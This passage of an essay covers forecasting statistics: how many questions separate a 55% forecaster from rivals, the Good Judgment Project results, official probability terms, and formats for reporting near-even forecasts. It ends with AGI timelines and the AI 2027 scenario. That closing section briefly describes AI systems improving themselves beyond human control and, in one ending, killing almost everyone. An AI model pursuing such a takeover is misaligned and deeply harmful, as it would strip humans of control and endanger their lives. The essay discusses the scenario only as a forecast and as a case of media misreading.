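At one question a week, that takes five years. Against a forecaster who always says 50%, A gains 0.0475 when the event happens and loses 0.0525 when it doesn't. A's average advantage falls to 0.0025 and the standard deviation falls to about 0.05, so A needs about 1,070 questions, or 20 years.

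Even these question counts are too low for a reliable test. At 270 questions the *expected* gap just reaches the bar, so the actual gap falls below it by chance about half the time. The last column of the table gives the number of questions A needs to pass the test four times in five.

| True chance, which A states | Rival's forecast | A's average advantage | Standard deviation | Questions until the expected gap passes | Questions to pass four times in five |
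|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 45% | 0.0100 | 0.0995 | 270 | 610 |
| 55% | 50% | 0.0025 | 0.0497 | 1,070 | 2,450 |
| 55% | 90% | 0.1225 | 0.3482 | 22 | 50 |
| 90% | 80% | 0.0100 | 0.0600 | 97 | 220 |

If *p* is the true chance and *d* is the rival's distance from it, the number of questions in the fifth column is 10.8 × *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *d*². Halving *d* therefore quadruples that number. In close contests, a few dozen questions are enough to expose a rival who forecasts 90%, but separating two cautious forecasters takes a great many. It takes fewer when the outcomes are more predictable, because luck plays a smaller part.

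An employee of the forecasting site Metaculus found much the same by simulation in *Comparing two forecasters in an ideal world*. One simulated forecaster always stated the true probability, and the others stated it with random errors. The true probabilities were spread evenly from 0% to 100%. In a tournament of 50 questions, a forecaster who was off by 6.5 points on average beat the perfect one about 24% of the time. B, who is off by ten points on every near-even question, would beat A about as often. Even with 100 questions and a fairly large difference in skill, a standard test detected the difference less than half the time.

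All these calculations assume that the questions are independent. Ten questions about one war may provide little more evidence than one question, so a record of 270 forecasts can contain far less evidence than 270 independent forecasts would.

### Lucky records

Luck is harder to spot when people hear only about the forecasters who were right. Suppose 100 people each guess the results of five even contests by tossing a coin. The chance of getting all five right is 1 in 32, so you would expect about three people to do it, and there is a 96% chance that at least one will. If a newspaper interviews one of them, its readers will see a perfect record that came from luck alone.

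A perfect record is some evidence of skill. Suppose 100 forecasters each pick the winners of five evenly matched contests. Ten are skilled and pick correctly 60% of the time, and the other 90 guess. Each skilled forecaster has an 8% chance of a perfect record, compared with 3% for each guesser. On average, 0.8 skilled forecasters and 2.8 guessers will have perfect records, so someone with a perfect record has a 22% chance of being skilled, up from 10% before the contests. People who hear of a forecaster because of her record should ask how many others were making forecasts.

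Testing the winners again on new questions can show whether they were skilled or lucky. The Good Judgment Project did this with the top 2% of each year's participants in its tournament, whom it named "superforecasters". In general they stayed ahead in later years, whereas if luck had put them at the top, their scores should have fallen back towards the average.

*The copier line*, a forum post, compares 527 entries on ForecastBench, a public benchmark of AI forecasting, with market prices for the same events. If all 527 had been exactly as good as the market, about 26 would have passed an ordinary 5% test for beating it through luck alone. Two passed, and none did after a correction for the number of tests. The market was significantly better than 442 of the entries.

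A prize for coming first also rewards gambling. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives the example of someone in 2023 who is forecasting American politics in 2025 and thinks the 2024 presidential election is 50/50. He can pick one candidate and make all his other forecasts as if that candidate had already won. He then has a 50% chance of doing brilliantly, and otherwise he fails completely.

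Suppose a tournament asks about 20 events that each have a 90% chance of happening if one candidate wins a toss-up election and a 10% chance if the other does. An honest forecaster says 50% every time and gets a Brier score of 0.25, where lower is better. A gambler bets on the first candidate and says 90% every time. He averages 0.09 if that candidate wins and 0.73 if not, so his expected score is 0.41, much worse than the honest forecaster's. But he has about an even chance of beating every honest competitor, so a tournament that rewards only the top entrant will often reward someone like him.

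### Whether 55% differs from 50% in practice

A large collection of forecasts can show whether forecasters who say 55% rather than 50% are being precise or, as a sceptic may suspect, only pretending to be. One forecaster's record seldom can, because it takes over a thousand questions to tell 55% from 50%.

In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues used 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people made for the Good Judgment Project between 2011 and 2015. The 380 yes-or-no questions were about world events, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb by a certain date. The researchers scored the forecasts before and after rounding each one to the middle of a broader category. If the last digits had been noise, rounding would not have worsened the scores, and it might have improved them by making overconfident people's forecasts less extreme.

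Rounding the forecasts to seven equal categories made the scores worse. Forecasts from 43% to 56%, for example, all became 50%. The table shows how much the average Brier score rose in four of the seven categories.

| Original forecast | All forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 43–56% | 1.3% | 1.8% |
| 57–71% | 2.3% | 7.0% |
| 72–85% | 4.3% | 16.2% |
| 86–100% | 3.4% | 85.8% |

The median loss in the middle category was also about 1%. These losses are small but statistically reliable, so the differences among forecasts between 43% and 56% carried some information.

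We should also expect a loss of only about 1%. A forecaster who is right to say 55% has an average Brier score of 0.2475, and rounding to 50% adds 0.0025, or 1%. The same five-point change would increase the score of someone who is right to say 99% by a much larger percentage, because her average is only 0.0099. So the small loss near 50% doesn't show that forecasters were less discerning there.

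Someone who can't remember the exact number in a forecast near 50% will do much less harm by recalling "about even" than by recalling "likely". When Friedman and colleagues rounded forecasts to only two categories, roughly "likely" and "unlikely", average scores became 31% worse. Under that scheme a 55% forecast becomes 75%, which worsens its expected score by 0.04, 16 times as much as rounding it to 50% would.

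The remaining 1% can matter to someone who uses the forecasts often. A person who bets a dollar at even odds on a 55% chance gains 10 cents on average, or $100 over 1,000 such bets. Someone who treats the chance as 50% has no reason to bet.

Few individuals can show that their own forecasts are this precise. For each person, the researchers looked for the smallest number of equal categories into which forecasts could be rounded without a statistically detectable loss of accuracy. The average superforecaster needed 11.3 categories, each about nine percentage points wide. That measure depends partly on how many questions someone answered, so it may understate real precision. An hour's training in probability and working in a team were both associated with more precise forecasts, while education and skill with numbers made no clear difference.

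These results apply to short-range questions. The average forecast came 76 days before its question closed, and the data include no events many years away. A 55% forecast for an event by 2050 may be as precise as one for an event by June, but nobody has a track record that could show it. The participants were volunteers, 83% of them men, and the analysis kept only those who made at least 25 forecasts in a year. They gave numbers, which the researchers then rounded, so the experiment doesn't show what the same people would have said in words.

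### Weighing track records

To be compared fairly, forecasters should answer the same questions at the same time. An event with a 55% chance in March may have a 95% chance by June. If it happens, the March forecast gets a Brier score of 0.2025 and the June forecast gets 0.0025, where lower is better, though the later forecaster may only have had more news to go on. Friedman and colleagues reduced this problem by averaging scores over all the days a question was open. Forecasters who choose their own questions can also look better than they are. A forecaster who always gives the correct probability averages 0.09 on events with a 90% chance and 0.2475 on events with a 55% chance, so skipping the close calls improves a forecaster's average without any gain in skill.

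The score should be proper, meaning that on average it rewards forecasters for reporting the probabilities they believe. The Brier score is proper, and so is the log score, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to whatever happened. A 55% forecast gets a log score of 0.598 if the event happens and 0.799 if it doesn't. The difference, 0.201, is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, 1.22, so adding differences in log scores is equivalent to multiplying likelihood ratios. The log score's drawback is an infinite penalty for giving 0% to something that happens. In the Good Judgment Project, 19% of forecasts were exactly 0% or 100%, which is one reason the researchers relied mainly on the Brier score.

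A proper scoring rule also penalizes a trick that works when forecasters are judged only on whether they picked the winner. A pundit gives a 40% chance to one dramatic event after another. When one happens, he looks far-sighted, and when one doesn't, he can say he never thought it likely. If each event really has a 5% chance, a rival who says 5% each time will have the better Brier score after a dozen questions about 98% of the time.

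A score means little alone, so the next step is to compare it with a baseline, such as the 0.25 earned by always saying 50%. *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* considers a Brier score of 0.085, an excellent-sounding result that a perfect forecaster would earn if every event had a 90.6% chance. A better baseline is a forecast anyone could have copied at the time, such as a market price, a crowd average or how often similar events had happened before.

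Another check is to compare a forecaster's average Brier score with the score she would expect if her probabilities were right. If she says 90% for every event, she should expect to average 0.09. If only 80% of the events happen, she will average 0.17, which shows that she was overconfident. This check can't replace a baseline, because someone who says 50% for every event always gets the 0.25 she expects.

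A test of forecasting skill should include many questions whose outcomes don't all depend on the same event, and some of them should be more predictable than a coin toss. Near-even questions alone hardly distinguish a skilled forecaster from one who always says 50%. For most people, the best reason to trust a forecaster's 55% is therefore how well her 10%, 30% and 80% forecasts have turned out, assuming that her skill carries over to near-even questions.

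### Finding skilled forecasters sooner

According to *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, in the newsletter *Telling the Future*, it takes about 100 separate questions to tell consistent forecasters from lucky ones. That is far fewer than 1,070, because real tournaments include many questions that are not close and people whose skill differs widely. When feasible, Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) recommend starting with thousands of forecasters, asking at least 100 questions that resolve within six to nine months and keeping the top 2%. They add that some tournaments can't do this because their questions take years to resolve.

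One way to save time is to score people against the crowd's forecast before anyone knows the outcome. If the crowd says 55%, a person who says 60% gets a proxy score of (0.60 − 0.55)², or 0.0025, and one who says 90% gets 0.1225. If the crowd is right, these are the amounts by which each person's Brier score will, on average, exceed the best possible average. The proxy score also doesn't depend on the luck of a single outcome. According to the newsletter, such methods are almost as good at evaluating forecasters as scoring them on results.

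A proxy score that compares forecasts with the crowd's gives a perfect mark to anyone who copies the crowd and a bad one to someone who correctly sees what the crowd has missed. This is a real risk with AI systems. *The copier line* describes a model whose forecasts tracked the market prices it had been shown so closely that it may only have been adjusting them. Good proxies are also scarce for questions about the distant future. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) stresses this problem for the study of threats to human survival.

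The title of a 2025 *Management Science* paper by Pavel Atanasov, Ezra Karger and Philip Tetlock states its main finding: *Full Accuracy Scoring Accelerates the Discovery of Skilled Forecasters*. Full accuracy scoring helps an organiser identify skilled forecasters sooner, but it doesn't make the outcome of a single 55% forecast more informative.

Another approach is to test the abilities that good forecasting requires. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, by Mark Himmelstein and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute, describes a one-hour test they developed that combines reasoning tasks with real forecasting questions. They report that it explains 75% of the variation in people's accuracy, and that the top fifth of those tested forecast about as well as known superforecasters. According to the newsletter's description of the same project, the figure is more than 60% for performance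 in other settings and about 40% for the reasoning tasks alone, and the test is better at identifying the worst forecasters than the best. The full test takes a month or more to score, because the real questions have to resolve.

Confidence is a poor guide to a forecaster's skill. In *Forecasting Social Science*, DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025) studied predictions of the results of social science experiments. The Social Science Prediction Platform had collected more than 53,000 predictions from over 4,700 people, and results were available for 66 of its 100 projects. People who were more confident in their forecasts were less accurate. Academics were slightly more accurate than others, but expertise in the relevant field did not help.

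Those forecasters were predicting the size of effects, so the study doesn't show that someone who says 55% is more skilled than someone who says 80%. But it is evidence against treating confidence as a sign of knowledge, as the students judging financial advisers did earlier. Past accuracy was a better guide, since people who did well on one study tended to do well on others. DellaVigna and Vivalt therefore recommend giving accurate forecasters more weight when combining predictions. They also recommend shrinking the combined forecast, because people overestimated the effects on average.

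## Reporting a forecast near 50%

An analyst with a 55% forecast usually has to pass it on to someone who will see only a sentence or a chart. She can use a word or a number, name one outcome or both, give a chance or a margin, add a range, or draw a picture. Researchers have tested most of these choices, but nearly all of their experiments used members of the public, and few covered probabilities between 50% and 60%.

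### Official words for 55%

In March 1951 the CIA's Office of National Estimates used the words "serious possibility" to describe the risk of Yugoslavia coming under Soviet attack that year. One of the people running the office, Sherman Kent, had meant a chance of about 65%. Jason Collins recounts in *Words of estimative probability* that when Kent asked members of the office's board, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

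Official bodies now assign a range of probabilities to each term for likelihood, but their ranges differ. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees American intelligence agencies, sets the ranges for all of them in *Analytic Standards* (2015), also known as Intelligence Community Directive 203. Analysts who express a likelihood must use the directive's terms, which include "roughly even chance" for 45% to 55% and "likely" for 55% to 80%. A forecast of exactly 55% falls in both ranges.

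*Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025), from the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), gives British analysts a "probability yardstick" on which "likely" runs from about 55% to about 75% and "realistic possibility" from about 40% to just under 50%. The yardstick has no term for chances from 50% to about 55%. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which summarises climate science for governments, uses "about as likely as not" for 33% to 66% and "likely" for 66% to 100%. It also allows "more likely than not" for any chance above 50%. NATO's 2016 intelligence standard uses "even chance" for 40% to 60%.

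| Chance | US intelligence | UK intelligence | IPCC | NATO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | "unlikely" or "roughly even chance" | "realistic possibility" | "about as likely as not" | "even chance" |
| 50% | "roughly even chance" | no term | "about as likely as not" | "even chance" |
| 55% | "roughly even chance" or "likely" | "likely" | "about as likely as not" | "even chance" |
| 70% | "likely" | "likely" | "likely" | "likely" |

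A 55% chance is therefore "likely" in a British intelligence assessment and "about as likely as not" in a climate report. The meaning of "likely" varies more across organisations than the table suggests, because the IPCC's band has no upper limit. An IPCC author can use the word for a 95% chance.

Fixed bands also make small changes look large. If an American analyst raises her estimate from 54% to 56%, her term changes from "roughly even chance" to "likely". The directive also tells analysts to explain how a major judgement differs from earlier ones, so she may have to explain what looks like a change of mind after a shift of two points.

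PHIA's reason for using words instead of a number such as 55% is that most intelligence judgements don't rest on quantitative data, and a number could look too precise. The yardstick also stops analysts from using words like "might" to avoid committing to a probability. But a reader has to turn the yardstick's word back into a probability before acting on it, which introduces its own error.

In the second of two experiments described below, lay people in Canada and the United States took "likely" to mean 63% on average, though their answers varied widely. If the true probability is 55%, a reader who takes "likely" to mean 63% worsens her expected Brier score by about 0.006, while one who takes "roughly even chance" to mean 50% worsens it by 0.0025. An American analyst who is allowed to use either term for 55% will usually mislead readers less with "roughly even chance".

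Some practitioners want broader bands. In The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, a former American analyst reports that only a tiny share of the thousands of assessments the analyst wrote and edited used the directive's framework. The analyst doubts that anyone can forecast human behaviour as finely as 55% and proposes four categories in place of seven. That doubt goes too far, because the Good Judgment Project's forecasters lost accuracy when researchers rounded their numbers, though the loss near 50% was small. One of the proposed categories, "possible", runs from 30% to 50%, so it would group 45% with 30% and separate it from 55%.

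The simplest fix is to print the number beside the official term, as in "a roughly even chance (about 55%)". The American directive does not forbid this, and PHIA's common standards allow British analysts to use wording from outside the yardstick as long as they state and explain its meaning. Publishing a table of terms is not enough, because readers often interpret the terms differently from the official bands even with the table in front of them.

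### Adding up words

Forecasts given in words cause another problem when a reader hears from more than one analyst. *Combining Probability Forecasts* (Mislavsky and Gaertig, 2021) reports eight studies with 7,334 people. When two advisers both gave a 60% chance, people tended to average the forecasts and stay at about 60%. When both said "likely", people were more inclined to conclude that the event was "very likely", as if the second forecast added to the first.

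In one of the studies described in Chicago Booth's *More People Will Buy Insurance If You Reframe the Odds*, two fictional advisers each called a rise in a stock's price "rather likely", which was 7 on the participants' ten-point scale. More than 29% of participants answered 8, 9 or 10. Among those who saw numerical forecasts instead, almost 90% did not go beyond the advisers' estimates.

If two American analysts each put an event at 55% and both write "likely", a minister who combines their reports may conclude that the event is "very likely", a term the directive reserves for 80% to 95%.

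A combined forecast more extreme than either adviser's is sometimes correct, as it was for the two analysts who held separate clues about an attack. Two independent clues that each move an analyst from even odds to 55% together justify about 60%, but if both analysts relied on the same clue, the answer is still 55%. The combined forecast should depend on whether the evidence is shared, not on whether the advisers used words or numbers. Mislavsky and Gaertig found no strong evidence that people assume advisers who use words have separate information. Strueder and Windschitl note in a follow-up that people also often ignore independence when they combine numbers. An analyst who passes on two forecasts should therefore say whether both rely on the same evidence.

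Near 50%, whether a phrase points toward an event happening or not happening can matter more than the probability it conveys. In *Combining verbal forecasts*, Teigen, Juanchich and Løhre (2022) gave 597 people in Britain and Ireland predictions about a stock from one analyst and then from a second who said the same thing. On average, people took "a chance" to mean 42% and "not completely certain" to mean 52%. Yet hearing "a chance" twice raised their rating of the stock's prospects by 0.86 on a scale of 1 to 10, while hearing "not completely certain" twice lowered it by 0.52.

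A second numeric forecast of "30–40%" or "60–70%" also raised ratings by about half a point. In a later study, 920 people saw either single forecasts or a pair. The estimate from "30–40%" and "60–70%" together was 2 percentage points above the midpoint of the two. Encouraging phrases raised the estimate to 4 points above the midpoint, and discouraging phrases lowered it to more than 6 points below.

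Verbal forecasts also hid disagreement between analysts. Participants in the later study thought analysts who said "30–40%" and "60–70%" disagreed, but thought those who said "a chance" and "rather likely" broadly agreed, although readers put those phrases at 41% and 60%. A summary in words can therefore make a committee look united when its members' forecasts fall on both sides of 50%.

### Credibility after a surprise

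Officials may prefer words because they expect less blame if the forecast turns out badly. But earlier experiments suggested that when an unlikely event happened, forecasters who had said "20%" kept more credibility than those who had said "unlikely". In *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, Collins and Mandel (2019) tested whether that holds for other forecasts.

In one study, 258 people imagined consulting a financial adviser about a stock. The adviser called a substantial rise "unlikely" or "likely", or gave it about a 20% or 70% chance. Participants read that they had followed the forecast by buying or not buying, and learned what the stock did. They then rated the adviser's accuracy, trustworthiness and share of the blame or credit. A repeat of the study with 601 people used 25% and 75%.

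Giving a number protected the adviser only when the stock rose after a low forecast. When the stock fell as expected, the adviser who had said "unlikely" got more credit than the one who had given a number. For high forecasts, the choice between a number and a word made no detectable difference, whether the stock rose or fell.

Collins and Mandel attribute this to the advice people infer from a forecast. "Unlikely" sounds like a recommendation not to buy, so the adviser gets the credit or blame for it. "A 20% chance" is more ambiguous because it also draws attention to the possible gain. "Likely" and "70%" both sound like reasons to buy. In the larger experiment, credibility depended strongly on whether the implied advice had worked out. Once the researchers controlled for that, the gap between the stated probability and the outcome was barely related to credibility.

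By this account, writing "likely" instead of "55%" gives an analyst little protection, since both point toward the event. The choice could matter more at 45%, because "unlikely" points away from the event and "a 45% chance" may not. Both claims are guesses, since the experiments didn't test any probabilities between 25% and 70%.

There is reason to be wary of "unlikely" near 50%, since participants in the larger experiment put the word at 48% on average, only 15 points below "likely". That result is odd, and some of them may have misunderstood the question, because Teigen's participants put "rather unlikely" at 27%.

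Collins and Mandel recommend giving the forecast as a number and the advice as a separate argument. A frost forecaster could write: "There is a 55% chance of frost. Covering the crop pays on average if it costs less than 55% of what you would lose to frost." The grower can then distinguish the forecast from the advice, which depends on her costs.

### One outcome or both

A number alone can also draw attention to one outcome. Teigen and colleagues asked participants whether a forecast directed their attention to the stocks going up, to their not going up, or to both. Participants said numerical forecasts mainly directed their attention to a rise, even when the stated chance was only 30–40%. This fits the earlier experiments in which people graded "70% for A" and "30% for B" differently after the same result.

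Writing "55% that it happens, 45% that it does not" makes the second outcome hard to overlook and shows that the two add up to 100%. The ODNI directive similarly tells analysts to assess plausible alternatives and address how likely they are. But none of these experiments compared naming both outcomes with naming only the more likely one, so the case for naming both is based on the errors people make when they see only one.

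In an election forecast, "55% to 45%" looks exactly like a vote count. Writing "a 55% chance of winning" helps prevent this confusion, and so does giving the expected vote share in the next sentence.

### A chance or a margin

An analyst who has both a chance and a margin should usually publish both, because readers make opposite errors when they see only one.

A margin also lets readers check more than who won. In the study described below, researchers collected 905 comments after the 2022 American midterm elections from people who had returned to a forecasting website. The site had shown vote shares with their spread and chances of winning. When asked to explain how much they trusted the forecast, 67 people mentioned that the result fell within the predicted range, 62 that the forecast had the right winner, and 8 the probability of winning.

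Many events have no margin to report. A hostage is either in a building or not, and inventing a scale for that question adds confusion. An analyst can instead give the probability and explain what it depends on.

### With or without a range

Adding a range to a forecast of an amount makes it slightly more persuasive. Gaertig and Simmons found this in their experiments on confidence intervals, described earlier, which tested 17,615 people. In several of them, participants saw a statistical model's best guess of the total points in an American football game, and some also read that there was a 75% chance the total would fall within 15 points of that guess.

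Across the sports studies, people chose the advice about 3 percentage points more often when it came with a range. In another study, about the preferences of 100 strangers, the share choosing the advice rose from 35% to 41% with a range, and a 95% range worked as well as a 75% range. Showing people the adviser's past performance did not change the effect of the range.

In one baseball study, the researchers gave some participants deliberately inaccurate predictions, and adding a range increased their appeal about as much as it did for good predictions. The experiments therefore show that forecasters don't lose influence by giving an honest range, but not that readers use the range to judge quality.

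A range around a probability, such as "55%, give or take 10 points", is harder to interpret than a range around a quantity. It could describe disagreement among analysts, doubts about the model, or how far the estimate may move next week. If the decision can wait, the most useful thing to add is how far the forecast is likely to move, as in "new satellite images on Thursday should move this to about 30% or 80%".

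Official bodies use a separate confidence rating to express doubts about the evidence. PHIA rates confidence as high, moderate or low, and says the rating can also indicate how easily the judgement might change. Under the American directive, analysts must not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. Readers can easily mistake "We have high confidence that this is likely" for a strong prediction, which would be a serious mistake if the forecast were 55%.

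Confidence ratings affect decisions. In *Uncertain About Uncertainty* (Padilla, Powell and colleagues, 2021), people used forecasts of night-time temperatures to decide how to allocate resources, in a scenario based on sending aid to alpaca farmers in Peru. They made more cautious judgements when the forecaster expressed lower confidence. Padilla's team recommend giving confidence ratings alongside the numbers.

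Adding a "low confidence" label to a forecast is sensible if the probability leaves out doubts about the model. If the forecaster has already moved from 70% to 55% because the model may be wrong, the label may lead readers to make the same adjustment again. The forecaster should say whether the probability already accounts for those doubts.

### A picture or a sentence

Padilla's participants saw a quantile dot plot, in which each dot represents an equal share of the probability. With 20 dots, each represents 5%, so a 55% chance of frost puts 11 dots below freezing and 9 above. The reader can count the dots and also see how cold or mild the night might be. Padilla and colleagues cite experiments in which people made better decisions under risk with these plots than with intervals, smooth curves or text.

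Such plots may work less well in politics. Yang, Cai and colleagues, in *Swaying the Public*, built a forecasting website for the 2022 governors' elections and recruited 1,327 people in 15 American states. Each participant who visited the site saw one of four displays:

- one cluster of 100 dots, each a possible result, on a scale from a Democratic win to a Republican win
- two clusters of dots, one for each candidate
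- two shaded bars, showing the range of each candidate's likely vote share
- an animated board on which balls bounced down through pegs and piled up as possible results

All four displays also had explanatory text. Participants rated their emotions, their trust and their intention to vote on seven-point scales, and many returned after the election.

Trust in forecasts rose by 0.5 points when the display favoured a Democrat and by 0.8 when it favoured a Republican, compared with participants' earlier trust in election forecasts generally. The two bars had the strongest effects overall. When a Republican was ahead, they raised trust and negative emotions more than the animated board did, and led to a voting intention 0.78 points higher than the single cluster of dots did.

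The single cluster was easy to understand but produced large gaps between Democrats and Republicans in emotion and trust. The two clusters seemed to reduce those gaps, but the researchers judged them the most confusing display. The board made people feel most positive, though about one in nine comments called it unscientific, random or irrelevant to elections. Yang's team chose not to recommend any of the four displays.

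The experiment doesn't show which display people understood best. Participants rated how understandable the forecast was, but the researchers didn't test whether they could read the odds correctly. They also didn't include a text-only group, because text conveys less and had given people a different picture of the election in earlier interviews. The sample was unusually engaged, with 77% reporting that they had voted, compared with turnout of 46%.

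Higher trust does not necessarily mean better understanding. Before the election, people most often said they trusted the forecast because it agreed with what they already believed. Afterwards, they most often said they trusted it because it had matched the results. In Nevada, the only one of the 15 states where the favourite lost, trust was about 0.3 points lower than the researchers estimated it would have been after a correct call.

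Yang's team had hoped that more of their close forecasts would be wrong, so that they could compare more states. They ask whether a future study could move forecasts near 50% across that mark for half the participants, and whether doing so would be ethical. Such an experiment would directly measure how much people blame a forecaster for narrowly favoring the losing candidate, but it would also give real voters numbers that the forecasters did not believe.

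In the interviews, 12 of 13 people thought a dot or other mark represented something real, such as a vote, a district or a poll. The website therefore stated that each dot represented one possible election outcome.

### Four versions of one forecast

Suppose an analyst has to rewrite "X is favoured at 55%" for an election between X and Y in which the errors in the forecast lead have a standard deviation of four points.

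| Version | Misreading it guards against | Misreading it invites |
|---|---|---|
| "X is likely to win." | that 55% is X's share of the vote | that X's chance is well above 55%, especially if a second analyst says the same |
| "X has a 55% chance of winning and Y has a 45% chance." | that Y's chances are negligible | that X will win by 55% to 45% |
| "Of 100 candidates given this chance, about 55 win and 45 lose." | that a defeat for X would prove the forecast wrong | that the figure says nothing about this election |
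| "We expect X to finish half a point ahead, but the result could be anywhere from 7 points behind to 8 ahead." | that X has a comfortable lead | that X has no advantage at all |

The version with 100 candidates may leave more readers unsure what to think, as the 100 simulated tennis matches did in YouGov's survey. The margin version gives the most information about the result, but it is the least useful to someone with an action threshold because she would have to work out the chance herself.

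For the general public, the second and fourth versions work well together: "X has a 55% chance of winning and Y has a 45% chance. We expect a gap of about half a point, and forecasts like this are often wrong by several points." An American intelligence analyst could write, "There is a roughly even chance (about 55%) that the convoy will leave this week, and a 45% chance that it will not."

No experiment has shown that any format prevents misreading in general. Numbers make readers less likely to add forecasts together, but some readers mistake them for vote shares. Ranges increase the appeal of bad advice as much as that of good advice. Even the displays that researchers altered to improve people's bets would have shown a true 55% as 58%. The experiments also measured different things, including trust, blame, emotion and willingness to follow advice, so a format that did well in one may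 do badly in another.

One house style doesn't suit every forecast, because readers use forecasts for different decisions. A grower deciding whether to cover a crop needs the probability, while a campaign preparing for a recount needs the expected margin. A committee comparing several reports needs numbers to see where the analysts differ. Before publishing a forecast that gives a candidate a 55% chance of winning, the analyst can show her sentence to a colleague who hasn't seen the forecast and ask how likely the candidate is to lose. If the answer is far from 45%, she should rewrite the sentence.

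## Using dates for advanced AI that mean a 50% chance

Forecasters usually give a date for advanced AI instead of a percentage. They most often forecast the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which many of them define as AI at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. A forecaster who says "AGI by 2030" usually means that 2030 is her median date, the date by which she thinks AGI is 50% likely to have arrived. The other 50% is the chance that it arrives later or never.

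Take an invented forecaster who, at the start of 2026, gives AGI a 20% chance by the end of 2027, 50% by the end of 2030 and 80% by the end of 2040. Her chances for each period might look like this:

| Period | Chance that AGI arrives in it | Chance that AGI has arrived by its end |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 8% | 8% |
| 2027 | 12% | 20% |
| 2028 | 11% | 31% |
| 2029 | 10% | 41% |
| 2030 | 9% | 50% |
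| 2031–2040 | 30% | 80% |
| After 2040, or never | 20% | – |

A newspaper that shortens this forecast to "AI by 2030" leaves out the 20% chance that AGI arrives by the end of 2027, which matters to a government that needs three years to set up an inspectorate. It also leaves out the 50% chance that AGI does not arrive by the end of 2030 and the 20% chance that it does not arrive by the end of 2040, which matter to an 18-year-old deciding whether to train as a doctor.

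The date also depends on what counts as the arrival of advanced AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, distinguishes the time until an AI has some capability, the time until it changes the physical world, and the time until human decisions no longer matter. Two people whose median dates are five years apart may have the same expectations but be giving dates for different events.

### Median and modal dates

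The modal date is the most likely date or year for an event. In the invented forecast it is 2027, more than three years before the median date. The two differ because AGI can't arrive before today but could arrive decades from now, so the probability is concentrated in the next few years and then declines over a long period. Although 2027 is the most likely year in this forecast, there is an 88% chance that AGI won't arrive that year.

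A writer describing the arrival of AGI in detail has to choose a particular year, and the modal year is a natural choice because no other year is more likely. But a story built entirely from likely steps can still be unlikely as a whole. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, the forecaster Eli Lifland gave the example of a writer who thinks some very strange event has a 3% chance each month. If she always writes the likelier option, nothing strange ever happens in her story, but the chance of at least one such event over three years is 1 − 0.97³⁶, or about 67%.

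Each step towards AGI may be likely to happen on schedule, but at least one will probably be delayed, so a scenario with no delays will probably have AGI arriving too early.

### The *AI 2027* scenario

Lifland was speaking about *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario he helped to write. Published in April 2025, it describes how AI systems might automate coding in early 2027, then AI research, and then improve themselves until they are far better than people at every cognitive task, all within about a year. In one of its two endings, the AIs kill almost everyone in 2030, and in the other the leading company slows down and keeps control. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, had resigned from OpenAI in 2024.

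Neither Kokotajlo nor Lifland thought AGI was more likely than not to arrive by the end of 2027. The table shows their median dates. Most come from *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, published in January 2026.

| When | Kokotajlo's median date | Lifland's median date |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024, as drafting began | 2027 | 2038 |
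| April 2025, at publication | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | end of 2030 | start of 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

*AI 2027* was set in the year that was Kokotajlo's median when the team started writing. His median moved later before they finished, and Lifland told AXRP that moving the events to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of work. By then the team considered 2027 roughly the single most likely year. In a comment on the forum post *My AI predictions for 2027*, one of them put the scenario at about his 80th percentile for speed, meaning he saw about a 20% chance of events moving at least that fast.

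The AI 2027 team said some of this at the time. Astral Codex Ten's launch post, *Introducing AI 2027*, answered "Sort of no" to whether the team really expected things to move so fast, and reported the change in Kokotajlo's median. The first footnote on the scenario's front page, quoted in *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, explained that the team's median was somewhat later and that the scenario showed "something like our mode".

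At the end of 2025 the AI Futures Project released a new model, described in *AI Futures Model* (2025), which put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than its previous model had. Newspapers reported this as a retreat. The Guardian's headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity", and the Irish Examiner's version, *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, opened by saying that Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". The business magazine Inc. said he had predicted the end of humanity in 2027, which happens in neither ending.

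The AI Futures Project replied that the coverage had made three mistakes:

- The Guardian, Inc. and the Daily Mirror implied that the authors had been confident about 2027.
- The Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror compared the old modal year with a date from the new model, run with median settings.
- The Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror also took the date displayed on the model's website for Kokotajlo's view, when it came from Lifland's settings.

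The second and third mistakes greatly exaggerate the change. Kokotajlo's median moved by about two and a half years between April 2025 and January 2026, and Lifland's by about three and a half. A reader who measured from the modal year, 2027, would think Kokotajlo's had moved by three and a half years. A reader who also mistook Lifland's new median for Kokotajlo's would think it had moved by seven and a half, three times the real figure. The newspapers were right that both men now expected AGI later, but wrong that they had withdrawn a confident prediction, since neither had made one.

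Critics replied that *AI 2027* had invited the misreading. Transformer's *The worst (and funniest) AI takes of 2025* (2025) noted that the title suggested AGI by 2027. It also quoted an OpenAI employee's response, "bro what", to Kokotajlo's statement that "our timelines were longer than 2027 when we published".

The critics have a point. The scenario's introduction calls it the authors' "best guess" and gives their goal as "predictive accuracy", so a reader who sees the title *AI 2027* will reasonably take 2027 as the prediction. The authors added a plain explanation of modal and median years to the page only in November 2025, more than seven months after publication. They also accept that they had not reported their old medians or their new modal year very prominently, and readers were always less likely to notice a footnote than the year in the title.

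### After the correction

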